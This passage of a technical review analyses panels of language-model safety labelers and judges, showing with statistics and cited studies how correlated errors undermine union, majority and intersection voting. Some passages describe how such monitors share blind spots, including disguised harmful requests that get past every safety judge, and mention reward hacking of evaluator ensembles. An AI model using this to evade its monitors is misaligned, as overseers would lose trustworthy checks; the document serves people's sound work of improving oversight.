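| Union | 1 − joint misses | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − joint false alarms |
| Intersection | *r*₁ + *r*₂ − 1 + joint misses | joint false alarms |

When labelers miss the same harmful items, union's recall falls, because union misses an item only when every labeler does. Intersection's recall rises, because labelers that miss the same items also catch the same items. Intersection flags a harmless item only when every labeler does, while a false alarm shared by several labelers counts only once under union.

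Correlation between labelers on harmful items therefore does not affect either rule's false-positive rate, and correlation on harmless items does not affect recall. A single correlation computed over all items mixes the two, and when harm is rare it reflects mostly the harmless items. Veterinary and medical researchers model the two correlations separately. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a paper on tests for an intestinal disease of sheep, uses one covariance term for infected animals and another for healthy ones.

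*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* analyzes data from patients who took the same stool test for colorectal cancer twice. The first test caught 9 of 10 cancers and correctly cleared 90.1 percent of the 1,299 other patients. If errors were independent, calling a patient positive when either test was positive would catch 99 percent of cancers and clear 81.1 percent of the others. In fact, this rule still caught only 9 of 10, because the second test missed the same cancer as the first, and it cleared 86.4 percent of the others. The correlation between the two results was 0.67 among patients with cancer and 0.48 among the rest. Ten cancers are too few to estimate the 0.67 precisely, a common problem when the condition is rare.

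Balasubramanian and colleagues construct an extreme case in which only the correlation between labelers' votes reveals an item's class. Each labeler flags half of the items in each class, so its votes alone give no information about the class. On items of one class, the labelers nearly all vote the same way, sometimes for a flag and sometimes against, while on items of the other class they split. With enough labelers, a rule can identify the class almost perfectly from how lopsided the vote is. No k-of-n rule can do this, because items that nearly all labelers flag belong to the same class as items that almost none flag.

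### The running example with a correlation of 0.4

Extending the two-labeler formula to three labelers requires a further assumption about how often all three fail together. The beta-binomial model provides one, in which each item has its own difficulty *q*, the probability that any given labeler gets it wrong, and the labelers err independently once *q* is fixed. They still tend to fail on the same items because some items have a higher *q* than others.

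The difficulties follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For an average error rate *p* and a correlation ρ, its two parameters are

α = *p* · *s* and β = (1 − *p*) · *s*, where *s* = 1/ρ − 1.

With ρ = 0.4, *s* is 1.5. The probability that all three labelers are wrong is then

(α / *s*) × ((α + 1) / (*s* + 1)) × ((α + 2) / (*s* + 2)).

Each factor is the chance that one more labeler is wrong, given that all the earlier ones were.

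Each labeler misses 20 percent of harmful answers, so α = 0.3. B misses 1.3/2.5 = 52 percent of the harmful answers that A misses, and C misses 2.3/3.5 = 66 percent of those that both A and B miss. The probability that all three miss a harmful answer is the product of these rates, 0.068, compared with 0.008 if their misses were independent. Union recall therefore falls from 0.992 to 0.932.

With a false-positive rate of 0.05, α is 0.075. The probability that all three labelers wrongly flag a negative item is then 0.05 × (1.075/2.5) × (2.075/3.5) = 0.0127, about 100 times the 0.000125 expected under independence.

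How often all three labelers flag a harmful answer can be calculated the same way, using the recall of 0.80 in place of the error rate. Multiplying the factors 0.80, 0.88 and 0.914 gives an intersection recall of 0.644, up from 0.512 when the labelers' errors are independent.

Intersection now flags 129 of the 200 harmful answers and 125 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 129 out of 254, or 0.51, compared with 0.99 if the labelers' errors were independent.

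| Rule | Recall, independent | Recall, ρ = 0.4 | False-positive rate, independent | False-positive rate, ρ = 0.4 | Precision, independent | Precision, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One labeler | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Union | 0.992 | 0.932 | 0.143 | 0.098 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Majority | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Intersection | 0.512 | 0.644 | 0.0001 | 0.013 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

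Every figure is now closer to the single labeler's. Union loses recall but raises fewer false alarms, while intersection finds more harmful answers but is less precise. Majority had almost three times the precision of one labeler and now has only slightly more. If the correlation were 1, the three labelers would always vote alike and all the rules would give the same result as A alone.

A small correlation already does much of the damage to intersection:

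| Correlation in both classes | Union recall | False alarms shared by all three, per 10,000 harmless answers | Intersection precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.992 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.981 | 16 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 0.932 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.869 | 298 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 500 | 0.25 |

If the labelers' mistakes are correlated on only one class of answers, one of the rules performs better than it would with fully independent labelers. With a correlation of 0.4 among harmful answers and none among harmless ones, intersection's recall rises to 0.644 and its precision stays at 0.99. With the correlation only among harmless answers, union's recall stays at 0.992 and its false-positive rate drops to 0.098, but intersection's precision falls to 0.45.

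Correlation also changes which rule is best. Under independence, majority was better than intersection unless a false alarm was at least about 10 percent worse than a miss. With a correlation of 0.4 in both classes, majority is better than intersection only if a miss is more than 7 times as bad as a false alarm. Union becomes better than majority when a miss is 27 times as bad, compared with 69 times under independence. An answer flagged by only one labeler now has a 3.6 percent chance of being harmful, which is above the base rate of 2 percent, whereas under independence its chance was below the base rate. This is because the other two labelers tend to miss the same harmful answers, so their approvals are weaker evidence that the answer is harmless than two independent approvals would be.

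Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested the beta-binomial model on panels made by asking one model the same question several times. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, predictions of accuracy that assumed independence had a median error of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the beta-binomial model. On a second dataset the errors were 9.3 and 0.4 points. They estimated the correlation from the same votes, which helps the fit. Repeated answers from one model are also interchangeable, unlike answers from three companies' models, so the beta-binomial figures for a mixed panel are an informed guess.

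In the model, all correlation comes from item difficulty, but labelers can also fail together on items that people find easy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tries to separate these two causes by testing whether models err independently given the true label and the item's difficulty, measured by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about it. On his main dataset, difficulty accounted for only about 7 percent of the accuracy that the panel lost through overlapping errors. The cause of the correlation makes no difference to a given panel's recall, but it matters to a developer who hopes to lower the correlation by replacing a model, since a replacement won't help much with answers that are hard for everyone.

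### The effective number of votes

Researchers often summarize a panel's correlation as the number of independent labelers that would be worth as much. The formula comes from survey statistics. If *n* errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* independent errors has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

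*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of 0.4, three labelers are equivalent to 1.67 independent votes, nine to 2.14 and a hundred to 2.46. As the number of labelers grows, the equivalent number of votes approaches an upper limit of 1/ρ, here 2.5. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 votes, and the limit at their correlation is about 2.6.

The formula assumes that all pairs of labelers are equally correlated. In practice researchers use the average correlation across pairs, and Kohli got nearly the same answer with a method that does not need the assumption. A more serious limitation is that the resulting number describes an average of errors, and neither union nor intersection computes an average. Treating the running example's panel as 1.67 independent labelers gives a joint miss rate of 0.20^1.67 = 0.068, which happens to match the beta-binomial result. For false alarms,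 the same shortcut gives a joint rate of 0.0068, about half the beta-binomial figure of 0.0127.

The number of effective votes also doesn't reflect how accurate the labelers are. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labeling products for online shops, reports about 2.6 effective votes among 21 judges, and that panel outperformed each of its members. Kohli's panel had a similar number but did no better than its best member.

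A panel also has no single effective number of votes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, objects to any reliance on pairwise correlation, and Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, show that the number depends on what the votes are used for. They compared 32 models with the spread of human labels on three language tasks. The panel was worth about 2 votes when scored as right or wrong, 2.3 to 3.8 human annotators when scored by how closely its mix of labels matched the human mix, and 4.2 to 6.5 when scored by how varied its errors were. They also construct a panel whose errors become more varied while its mix of labels gets further from the human one.

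### Pairwise correlations do not determine joint failure

Suppose three labelers are each wrong on half of the items, and every pair is independent. It seems to follow that all three are wrong on one item in eight, but Chen shows that the rate can also be zero or one in four. Let A and B err independently, so that the four combinations below are equally common, and let C's errors depend on theirs:

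| A | B | C errs if exactly one of A and B does | C errs if both or neither of A and B do |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | wrong |
| wrong | right | wrong | right |
| right | wrong | wrong | right |
| wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| **All three wrong** | | **never** | **1/4 of items** |

In both columns, C is wrong half the time, and neither A's result alone nor B's alone helps predict C's, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. If these items are harmful, union recall is 1 under the first arrangement and 3/4 under the second, compared with 7/8 for fully independent labelers. The first arrangement, despite its perfect union recall, has a majority recall of only 1/4, compared with 3/4 under the second.

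The same gap exists in less contrived panels. If we know only the error rates of A, B and C and that every pair has a correlation of 0.4 in each class, union recall could be anywhere from 0.896 to 0.992, and intersection precision anywhere from 0.37 to 1.

Chen's alternative to a smooth spread of difficulty is a common shock model, in which all labelers get an item wrong together with some probability and otherwise err independently. To match a miss rate of 0.20 and a correlation of 0.4, the shock must affect 9.1 percent of harmful answers, and each labeler must miss 12 percent of the rest. Three labelers then have a union recall of 0.908, compared with 0.932 in the beta-binomial model. Using a common shock for harmless answers as well lowers intersection precision from 0.51 to 0.38.

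The choice of statistical model matters more with larger panels. With nine labelers, union recall rises to 0.980 in the beta-binomial model but stays at 0.909 with the common shock, because adding labelers doesn't recover the answers that all of them miss. The effective number of votes is 2.14 in both models.

Chen proves a similar result for a standard model in which a normally distributed hidden factor makes the labelers' errors correlated. If the real errors contain a common shock, a model fitted to pairs is exact for two labelers, but as the panel grows, it eventually underestimates joint failure by a factor that increases without limit. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 of the language models Chen tested failed together about 2.5 times as often as the fitted model predicted.

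The normal model in that calculation uses the correlation between the hidden scores behind the right-or-wrong results. This is usually higher than the correlation between the results themselves (0.78 against 0.53 on the mathematics problems). An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the lower figure, which made the discrepancy look 32-fold.

### A ceiling on every rule that picks a member's answer

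Chen's central theorem avoids correlation altogether. Let *w* be the share of items on which every labeler is wrong. Any rule that always returns an answer given by at least one of the labelers has

accuracy ≤ 1 − *w*.

The ceiling holds because there is no right answer to pick on an item that every labeler gets wrong. Chen credits the ceiling to older work on combining classifiers and extends it to language-model systems that vote, debate or route each question to one model. Only a rule that picks a correct labeler whenever there is one will always reach it. Such a rule can beat the best single labeler by at most that labeler's error rate minus *w*.

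In the running example with a correlation of 0.4, all three labelers are wrong on 1.4 percent of answers, which caps the combined accuracy at 98.6 percent. A single labeler is right on 94.7 percent of answers, majority vote on 95.8 percent, and intersection on 98.0 percent, the same as never flagging anything.

The theorem covers union, majority and intersection, since each returns a label that at least one member gave. Even union, which needs only one vote to flag an item, misses a harmful answer that all three labelers miss. Recall on harmful answers therefore cannot exceed one minus the joint miss rate, and union reaches that limit, which is 0.932 here. On harmless answers, the false-positive rate cannot fall below the joint false-alarm rate, and intersection reaches that limit.

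To get past the ceiling, a developer has to overrule a unanimous panel on some items, for instance by having a person read answers that no model flagged. The votes can't be used to choose which of those answers to read. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves the equivalent for judges that give numerical scores: averaging doesn't remove an error they all share, and their disagreement doesn't reveal it, so finding it takes outside evidence or further assumptions. In the running example, about 14 of the roughly 8,850 answers that no labeler flags are harmful. Someone who read 1,000 of those answers at random would expect to find one or two harmful ones.

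## How often language models make the same mistakes

The running example's error correlation of 0.4 is close to what researchers find when they test mixed groups of language models. Most of their averages lie between 0.25 and 0.55. Nearly all of these figures come from question answering and similar tasks, so applying them to safety labels takes some guesswork.

### Measured correlations

Kohli tested one of the panels most similar to a group of labelers. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as the reference label. Each model got between 28 and 36 percent of the pairs wrong. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 across the 36 pairings of models, ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. At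 that average, nine models are worth only about 2.2 independent votes.

If the nine models in Kohli's panel had made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right on about 94 percent of items. It was right on 72.0 percent, and the best single model, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8 percent. On two similar datasets and on a test of choosing the better of two chatbot answers, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. These comparisons understate the value of a panel a little, because nobody can tell which model is best without reference labels. The panel's members were right on 67.5 percent of items on average, so a developer who picked one at random could expect to score 4.5 points below the panel's 72.0 percent.

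Other groups of models have similar correlations:

| Task | Models | Mean error correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inference from sentences, three datasets (Kohli) | 9 | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| Choosing the better of two answers (Kohli) | 9 | 0.44 |
| Judging claims, false claims only (Gorbett and colleagues) | 15 | 0.25 |
| Mix of easier tests (Chen) | 15 | 0.46 |
| Harder multiple-choice questions (Chen) | 15 | 0.38 |
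| Competition mathematics (Chen) | 67 | 0.53 |
| Competitive programming (Chen) | 18 | 0.27 |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice (Chen) | 52 | 0.25 |

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured, across over 350 models, how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and reported that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

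These percentages don't carry over to yes-or-no labels. If two labelers are both wrong about whether an answer is harmful, they have given the same wrong label, so their agreement when both are wrong would always be 100 percent. For a safety panel, the relevant measure is how often the labelers are wrong on the same items. The multiple-choice results are still evidence that models do not simply guess when they fail, since guesses would be spread across the wrong options.

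Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models share more of their wrong answers. On the smaller leaderboard, their regression implies that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same wrong answer about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Having the same developer adds only 2 points. On the larger leaderboard, accuracy adds less (5 points) than a common developer (6.6) or a common architecture (7.6). Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Anyone who upgrades every labeler on a panel should therefore expect fewer errors, but shouldn't expect the remaining ones to be independent.

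A labeler can also share a mistake with the chatbot it is checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the other models, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Labeler B shares the chatbot's mistake about the 2,000 mg paracetamol dose because both checked only the day's total.

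### Items that every model gets wrong

The recall of a union depends on how often all the labelers fail on the same item, and pairwise correlations do not determine this rate. In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Chen found almost the same share with many more models. All 67 models, from 21 developers, failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. Because there were so few joint failures, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. Joint failure was about 2.5 times as common as pairwise correlations predict, but this estimate is based on those 17 problems and has a 90 percent interval of 1.7 to 3.4. On a harder set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed the same 13 of 298, and in competitive programming, 18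 models all failed the same 5 of 63.

The excess over the pairwise prediction grows with the number of models. When Chen drew smaller groups at random from the 67 models, the ratio of observed to predicted rose steadily from 1 for two models to 2.5 for the full set. A statistical model fitted to pairs is therefore probably fairly accurate for a panel of three.

The question format greatly affects how often all models fail together. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong. He then removed the answer options from questions in the same set and had the models write their own answers, which a panel of five language models graded. Every model failed the same 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7 percent. With only a few options, at least one of 52 models is likely to guess correctly, and a yes-or-no label is even easier to guess. But a large panel can still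 be all wrong if its labelers follow the same misleading cue instead of guessing. Kohli's nine models had only three options, and all nine missed one item in twenty.

Chen also formed all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models. On average, majority vote was 2 points less accurate than the panel's best member on the easier tests and 10 points less accurate on the harder ones. Two weaker models can outvote a better one even when the correlation between the models' errors is low. In the Colombian law test of Manrique and colleagues, a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

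### Wrong reference labels and hard items

Some of these joint errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. If annotators mark a harmful answer as harmless and all three labelers correctly flag it, the scorer records a joint false alarm.

A few mistakes by the annotators can make the labelers' errors look correlated when they are independent. In the running example, with a 2 percent base rate and independent errors, suppose that 1 percent of the 9,800 answers labeled harmless are actually harmful. All three labelers flag about half of those 98 answers. Intersection then appears to raise 51 false alarms instead of 1, its apparent precision drops from 0.99 to 0.67, and the labelers' errors on harmless answers appear to have a correlation of 0.10 instead of 0.

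Bad questions are common among the items that every model fails. All 15 models missed the same five Colombian law questions. One is about a government resolution that the prompt did not include, one is ambiguous, and one depends on a point that legal scholars dispute. Only one model correctly answered another question, which has an option that reads "thirty percent (10%)".

In Kohli's data, all nine models missed the same 51 items. The reference label is open to doubt on 22 of these, because fewer than half of the hundred annotators chose it. At least half chose it on the other 29, which is still far more shared misses than independent errors would produce. The models also tended to make the same kind of error. They wrongly found a contradiction on 26 of the 51 items, although contradictions make up only 16.5 percent of the whole set.

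Models may also make the same mistakes because some items are hard. To test this, Kohli sorted the items into thirds by how much the annotators disagreed, then shuffled each model's errors within each third. Shuffling keeps any correlation between the models' errors that comes from this measure of difficulty and removes the rest. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. With ten difficulty groups instead of three, difficulty explained 13.5 percent of the panel's lost accuracy, up from about 7 percent.

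Disagreement among people is an imperfect measure of what is hard for a model, so difficulty could contribute more than this estimate suggests. But a safety team usually relies on people to catch what the labelers miss, so the errors that matter most are the ones people would not make. Difficulty also seems to matter more for joint failure than for the average correlation, since 36 of the 51 joint failures are in the third of items where the annotators disagreed most. The reference labels are also least reliable there, so it is hard to separate the effect of difficulty from errors in the labels.

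Kohli's items were unusually contentious. At least 80 percent of annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000, and on those the nine models were worth 2.7 votes instead of 2.2. The models' errors might therefore be somewhat less correlated on a safety dataset of mostly clear cases, though the difference in Kohli's data is small.

The highest published correlations need the most caution because they partly reflect how error was defined. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events with known outcomes, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so the unpredictability of the events counts as shared error. Two forecasters who knew the exact probability of every event would have a correlation of 1. In Kim and colleagues' résumé test,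 20 models rated how well applicants fitted jobs, and the correlation was about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different developers. Error was measured against a human rating, so any peculiarity in the human ratings also raises the correlation.

### Mixing model families

The usual remedy is to choose labelers from different developers, on the theory that different training produces different mistakes. It helps less than one would expect. Kohli's panel had two pairs of models from the same developer, OpenAI and Meta, and both pairs had a correlation of 0.44. Pairs from different developers averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers:

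- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60
- GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.59
- Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3, at 0.56

The least correlated pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout at 0.16, also came from different developers. Using models from different developers makes pairs like this one available, but knowing who developed each model is not enough to identify them.

Kohli's panel included a trio from the same three developers as the labelers Mo and colleagues used: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their three pairwise correlations average 0.57, which makes the trio equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. The average trio from Kohli's panel was equivalent to 1.7 and the best one to nearly 2.0. A set made up of the most accurate model from each of the seven developers was equivalent to 1.9 votes, less than the 2.1 of an average set of seven, because the best models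 tended to fail on the same hard items.

Results from other tasks are similar. Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they chose the same answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 was grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Chen's easier tests, the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them, and in his harder test it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them.

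Even when mixing model families lowers the correlation, joint errors may hardly change. Gorbett and colleagues measured both in 15 open models from five families, using probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether a claim is true. For one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. The rate of joint errors, where both probes accepted a false claim, was 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. For another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but joint errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

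This is partly because two of the families contributed only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Without them, joint errors with the second type of probe were 8.4 percent either way. The choice of individual models mattered far more than the choice of families, since joint errors ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across pairs and datasets. These results come from probes, and the models' written verdicts might behave differently.

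The probes were wrong on roughly a fifth of false claims, and at that error rate about half of the joint errors would occur even without correlation. Lowering the correlation helps more when labelers have few false alarms. In the beta-binomial version of the running example, lowering it from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the false alarms that all three labelers share from 106 to 64. Intersection's precision rises from 0.54 to 0.65, while union's recall rises only from 0.94 to 0.96. But more varied labelers help little if they are also less accurate. If each labeler's false-positive rate also rose from 5 to 7.5 percent, the three would again share 106 false alarms.

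Combining answers from different models works better than combining repeated answers from one model. Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model, compared with 0.42 between six models of similar accuracy. Combining three of these models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than combining three answers from the best one. On mathematics the advantage was 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

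A developer can measure how often the labelers make the same mistakes on a labeled sample, instead of inferring it from which companies made the models. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilized after 200 to 300 items. Safety labels need separate estimates for harmful and harmless items, however, and if 2 percent of answers are harmful, finding 200 harmful ones takes a random sample of about 10,000.

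### Prompts, reasoning and rating scales

Changing the instructions is easier than changing the models. Kohli reran all nine models with a reworded prompt, with the answer options reversed, and with more randomness in the output. The average correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40 each time. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised it to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0 to 69.2 percent. Kohli attributes this to the models reasoning alike and so reinforcing the same errors. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately.

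Each of these changes applied to all nine models at once. The results therefore rule out one unlucky wording as the cause of the correlation, but provide little evidence about panels in which every labeler has its own prompt. In the paracetamol panel, a developer could tell A to check single doses and B to check daily totals. Their misses would probably overlap less, and a union would catch answers that break either rule. An intersection would miss most of these answers, because each labeler would be checking for a different fault.

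Rating scales can bias many labelers in the same direction. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences, using four scales and three levels of detail in the prompt. Groups of 15 people had rated the same sentences from 1 to 7. On a scale from −3 to 3, the models rated the sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than people did, after conversion to the 1-to-7 scale. The models probably treated zero as "neutral", when it was only the middle of the scale. Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced the effect.

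If a developer gives this scale to every labeler and flags everything above a fixed score, the labelers will probably share false alarms caused by the scale rather than the models. Using different scales for different labelers might make these errors overlap less. The developer would still have to check whether two labelers err on the same sentences, because a change in average bias does not show this.

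Vaugrante and Hagendorff also gave the models the correct answers to difficult exam questions and had them judge whether 600 responses were right. The choice of model had the largest effect, changing the share of errors that came from accepting a wrong answer by up to 56 percentage points, while detailed prompts lowered it by 29 points. This is another reason to mix models, since a lenient labeler and a strict one make opposite kinds of mistakes. The average accuracy of 96.5 percent is less informative, because the reference label for 553 responses was the verdict that at least 90 percent of the tested set-ups had given. A mistake that nearly all of them shared would have counted as correct.

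### Shared blind spots in safety labeling

Safety labels depend on a policy as well as on facts, so errors could be either less or more correlated than in question answering. Models differ in how strictly they apply a policy, which could lower the correlation. For example, Labeler C flags all dosing advice, so it raises false alarms that A and B do not. But labelers may also have learned the same superficial signs of a safe answer, in which case they will miss the same harmful answers.

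Apologies seem to be one of those signs. In the apology test by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, nine of the 11 judges favored the apologetic copy, by margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. Those nine came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic and OpenAI. Cohere, where both researchers worked, developed the other two.

The order of the answers also influenced the judges, but not all in the same direction. When comparing answers from two chatbots, Llama 3 70B shifted 18 points toward whichever came first, while Claude 3 Haiku shifted 29 points toward whichever came second. A mixed panel can cancel this kind of bias. It can do little to reduce the apology bias, because most of the available models are biased in the same direction. The judges date from 2023 and 2024 and were choosing between answers, so newer models that label one answer at a time may be less susceptible to these biases.

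Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven models built for safety labeling on about 35,500 answers to Chinese requests that hide their harmful content in one of 21 ways. Overall, the models caught between 23 and 64 percent of the unsafe answers, but on one type of disguised request, none caught more than 13.8 percent and the weakest caught 0.7 percent. PolyGuard missed most of the unsafe answers of this type even though it flagged 69 percent of all the safe answers in the test, so leniency does not explain its misses.

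A union of any three of these judges would find at most 41 percent of the unsafe answers of this type, even if no two judges caught the same answer. An intersection would find at most 13.8 percent. The average recall over all 21 types does not show this, and it is a poor guide when users can choose the disguise, because someone who wants to get past the panel will use whichever type works. A type that gets past one judge may well get past the others.

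The judges' true recall could be even lower than these figures, because three other language models produced most of the reference labels. Experts checked only a fifth of the labels where the three models agreed, and larger samples where they disagreed. If the three models missed some of the same unsafe answers as the judges, the reference labels would mark those answers as safe, and the judges' errors on them would not be counted.

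On two other types of disguised request, the median judge also wrongly flagged 42 and 32 percent of the safe answers. Yang and colleagues give these rates for each judge separately, so the rates don't show how often the judges flagged the same answers. If the judges mostly flagged the same ones, requiring several votes would remove few of these false alarms.

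## Union, majority and intersection tested against reference labels

Measuring how shared mistakes affect a panel's labels requires merging the votes and scoring the result against reference labels. Researchers have done this for proofs, program feedback, database queries, medical abstracts and harmful answers, but mostly with only one or two merging rules. Many of them count approvals instead of flags, so their unanimous approval is equivalent to a union of flags.

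### Trading misses for false alarms

Grayzel's experiment with three proof graders allows the fullest comparison. It gives results for each model, each pair and the whole trio, so the figures for all three rules follow from adding and subtracting the overlaps. Experts failed 659 of the 1,000 proofs and passed 341. If a model's "fail" counts as a flag, the results are:

| | Bad proofs flagged | Good proofs flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
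|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 596 | 64 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Union | 614 | 76 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Majority | 552 | 30 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Intersection | 445 | 12 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.97 |

Compared with majority, union catches 62 more bad proofs but wrongly rejects 46 more good ones. Intersection wrongly rejects 18 fewer good proofs than majority but misses 107 more bad ones. Union makes the fewest errors overall, 121 compared with 137 for majority and 226 for intersection, as expected when two thirds of the proofs are bad. DeepSeek alone makes 127 errors, so the other two models add little.

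The ranking changed when Grayzel repeated the test on 435 proofs from another benchmark, of which experts had marked 341 as failing. Majority made 38 errors, union 46 and intersection 62. Union wrongly rejected 39 of the 94 good proofs, and DeepSeek alone rejected 37 of those 39. DeepSeek had agreed with the experts most on the first benchmark but agreed least on the second. The strictest member of a union can therefore add many more false alarms on one set of items than on another.

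Some of union's misses come from the grading scale. On the first benchmark, all three models passed 45 proofs that the experts had failed. The experts had given 32 of these a 4 or 5 out of 7, just below the pass mark of 6. The prompt allowed only the grades 0, 1, 6 and 7, so the closest grades available for a proof worth a 5 were 1 and 6. Adding more models with the same prompt would not remove this restriction.

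Systematic reviews pool all the studies on a medical question. Reviewers have a strong reason to prefer union, because an eligible paper that they discard at the start never reaches the analysis. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu et al., 2025) tested both union and intersection on abstracts from 23 reviews, using pairs of screeners that were either two models or a model and a person. A vote to include a paper counts as a flag here, and the reference was the set of papers that the original reviewers had included.

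On a test set of 800 abstracts, 271 of them eligible, 66 pairings found every eligible paper, with a best precision of 0.458. GPT-3.5 alone, with a prompt that pushed it to include papers, had the same recall and precision, so a second screener wasn't needed for perfect recall and didn't reduce false alarms. On the full search results of 119,695 abstracts, where only about 0.2 percent were eligible, the best precision fell to 0.145.

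A similar study, *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews*, tested two unions on different clinical questions. The union of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro found 99 percent of the eligible papers, with a confidence interval starting at 91 percent, and wrongly included 30 percent of the rest. The union of Claude and GPT-4o found 94 percent and wrongly included 24 percent. The researchers added both unions after their main analysis.

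### Labelers that approve too readily

Union can also make up for labelers that rarely mark anything invalid. Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. People checked the feedback from six of the models that wrote it and found 453 of 5,973 comments invalid, or 7.6 percent. About four fifths of the invalid comments made a wrong suggestion, and the rest referred to code that wasn't in the program.

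Most of the judges approved over 96 percent of the valid comments but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5 percent, and also approved the fewest valid comments, 83.8 percent. If an "invalid" verdict is a flag, recall depends on the rule as follows:

| Rule | Invalid comments caught |
|---|---:|
| Union | 74% |
| Four flags of 14 | 30.9% |
| Majority | 19.2% |
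| Intersection | 2% |

All 14 judges missed the remaining 26 percent of invalid comments. If their errors were independent, they would all miss only about 10 percent, even if each judge caught just 15 percent. Union could also wrongly reject up to 42 percent of the valid comments, since the judges unanimously approved only 58 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because some judges returned no usable verdict instead of objecting.

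Jain and colleagues chose the rule that best estimated what share of each model's feedback was valid. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points for one of the six models. Majority voting's largest error was 14.8 points, which fell to 4.8 after they repaired most of the missing verdicts. Rejecting a comment once four judges had flagged it reduced the largest error to 2.8 points.

The individual labels are much worse than that figure suggests. The four-flag rule approves 95.5 percent of valid comments and catches 30.9 percent of invalid ones, which implies roughly these counts:

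| | Invalid | Valid | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Panel rejects | 140 | 248 | 388 |
| Panel accepts | 313 | 5,272 | 5,585 |
| Total | 453 | 5,520 | 5,973 |

Almost two thirds of the panel's rejections are wrong. Its estimate that 93.5 percent of the comments are valid is still close to the true 92.4 percent, because the 248 valid comments it rejects largely offset the 313 invalid ones it accepts. The panel mislabels 561 comments in all, whereas accepting every comment would mislabel 453.

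With these rates, the errors cancel out only when 6.1 percent of the comments are invalid. GPT-4's share was 13.5 percent, so its estimate should have been off by more than 5 points. The largest error was only 2.8 points, so the judges must have flagged GPT-4's comments more often than their average rates imply. This reduced the error for GPT-4, but the rates may not shift in a helpful direction for the next model.

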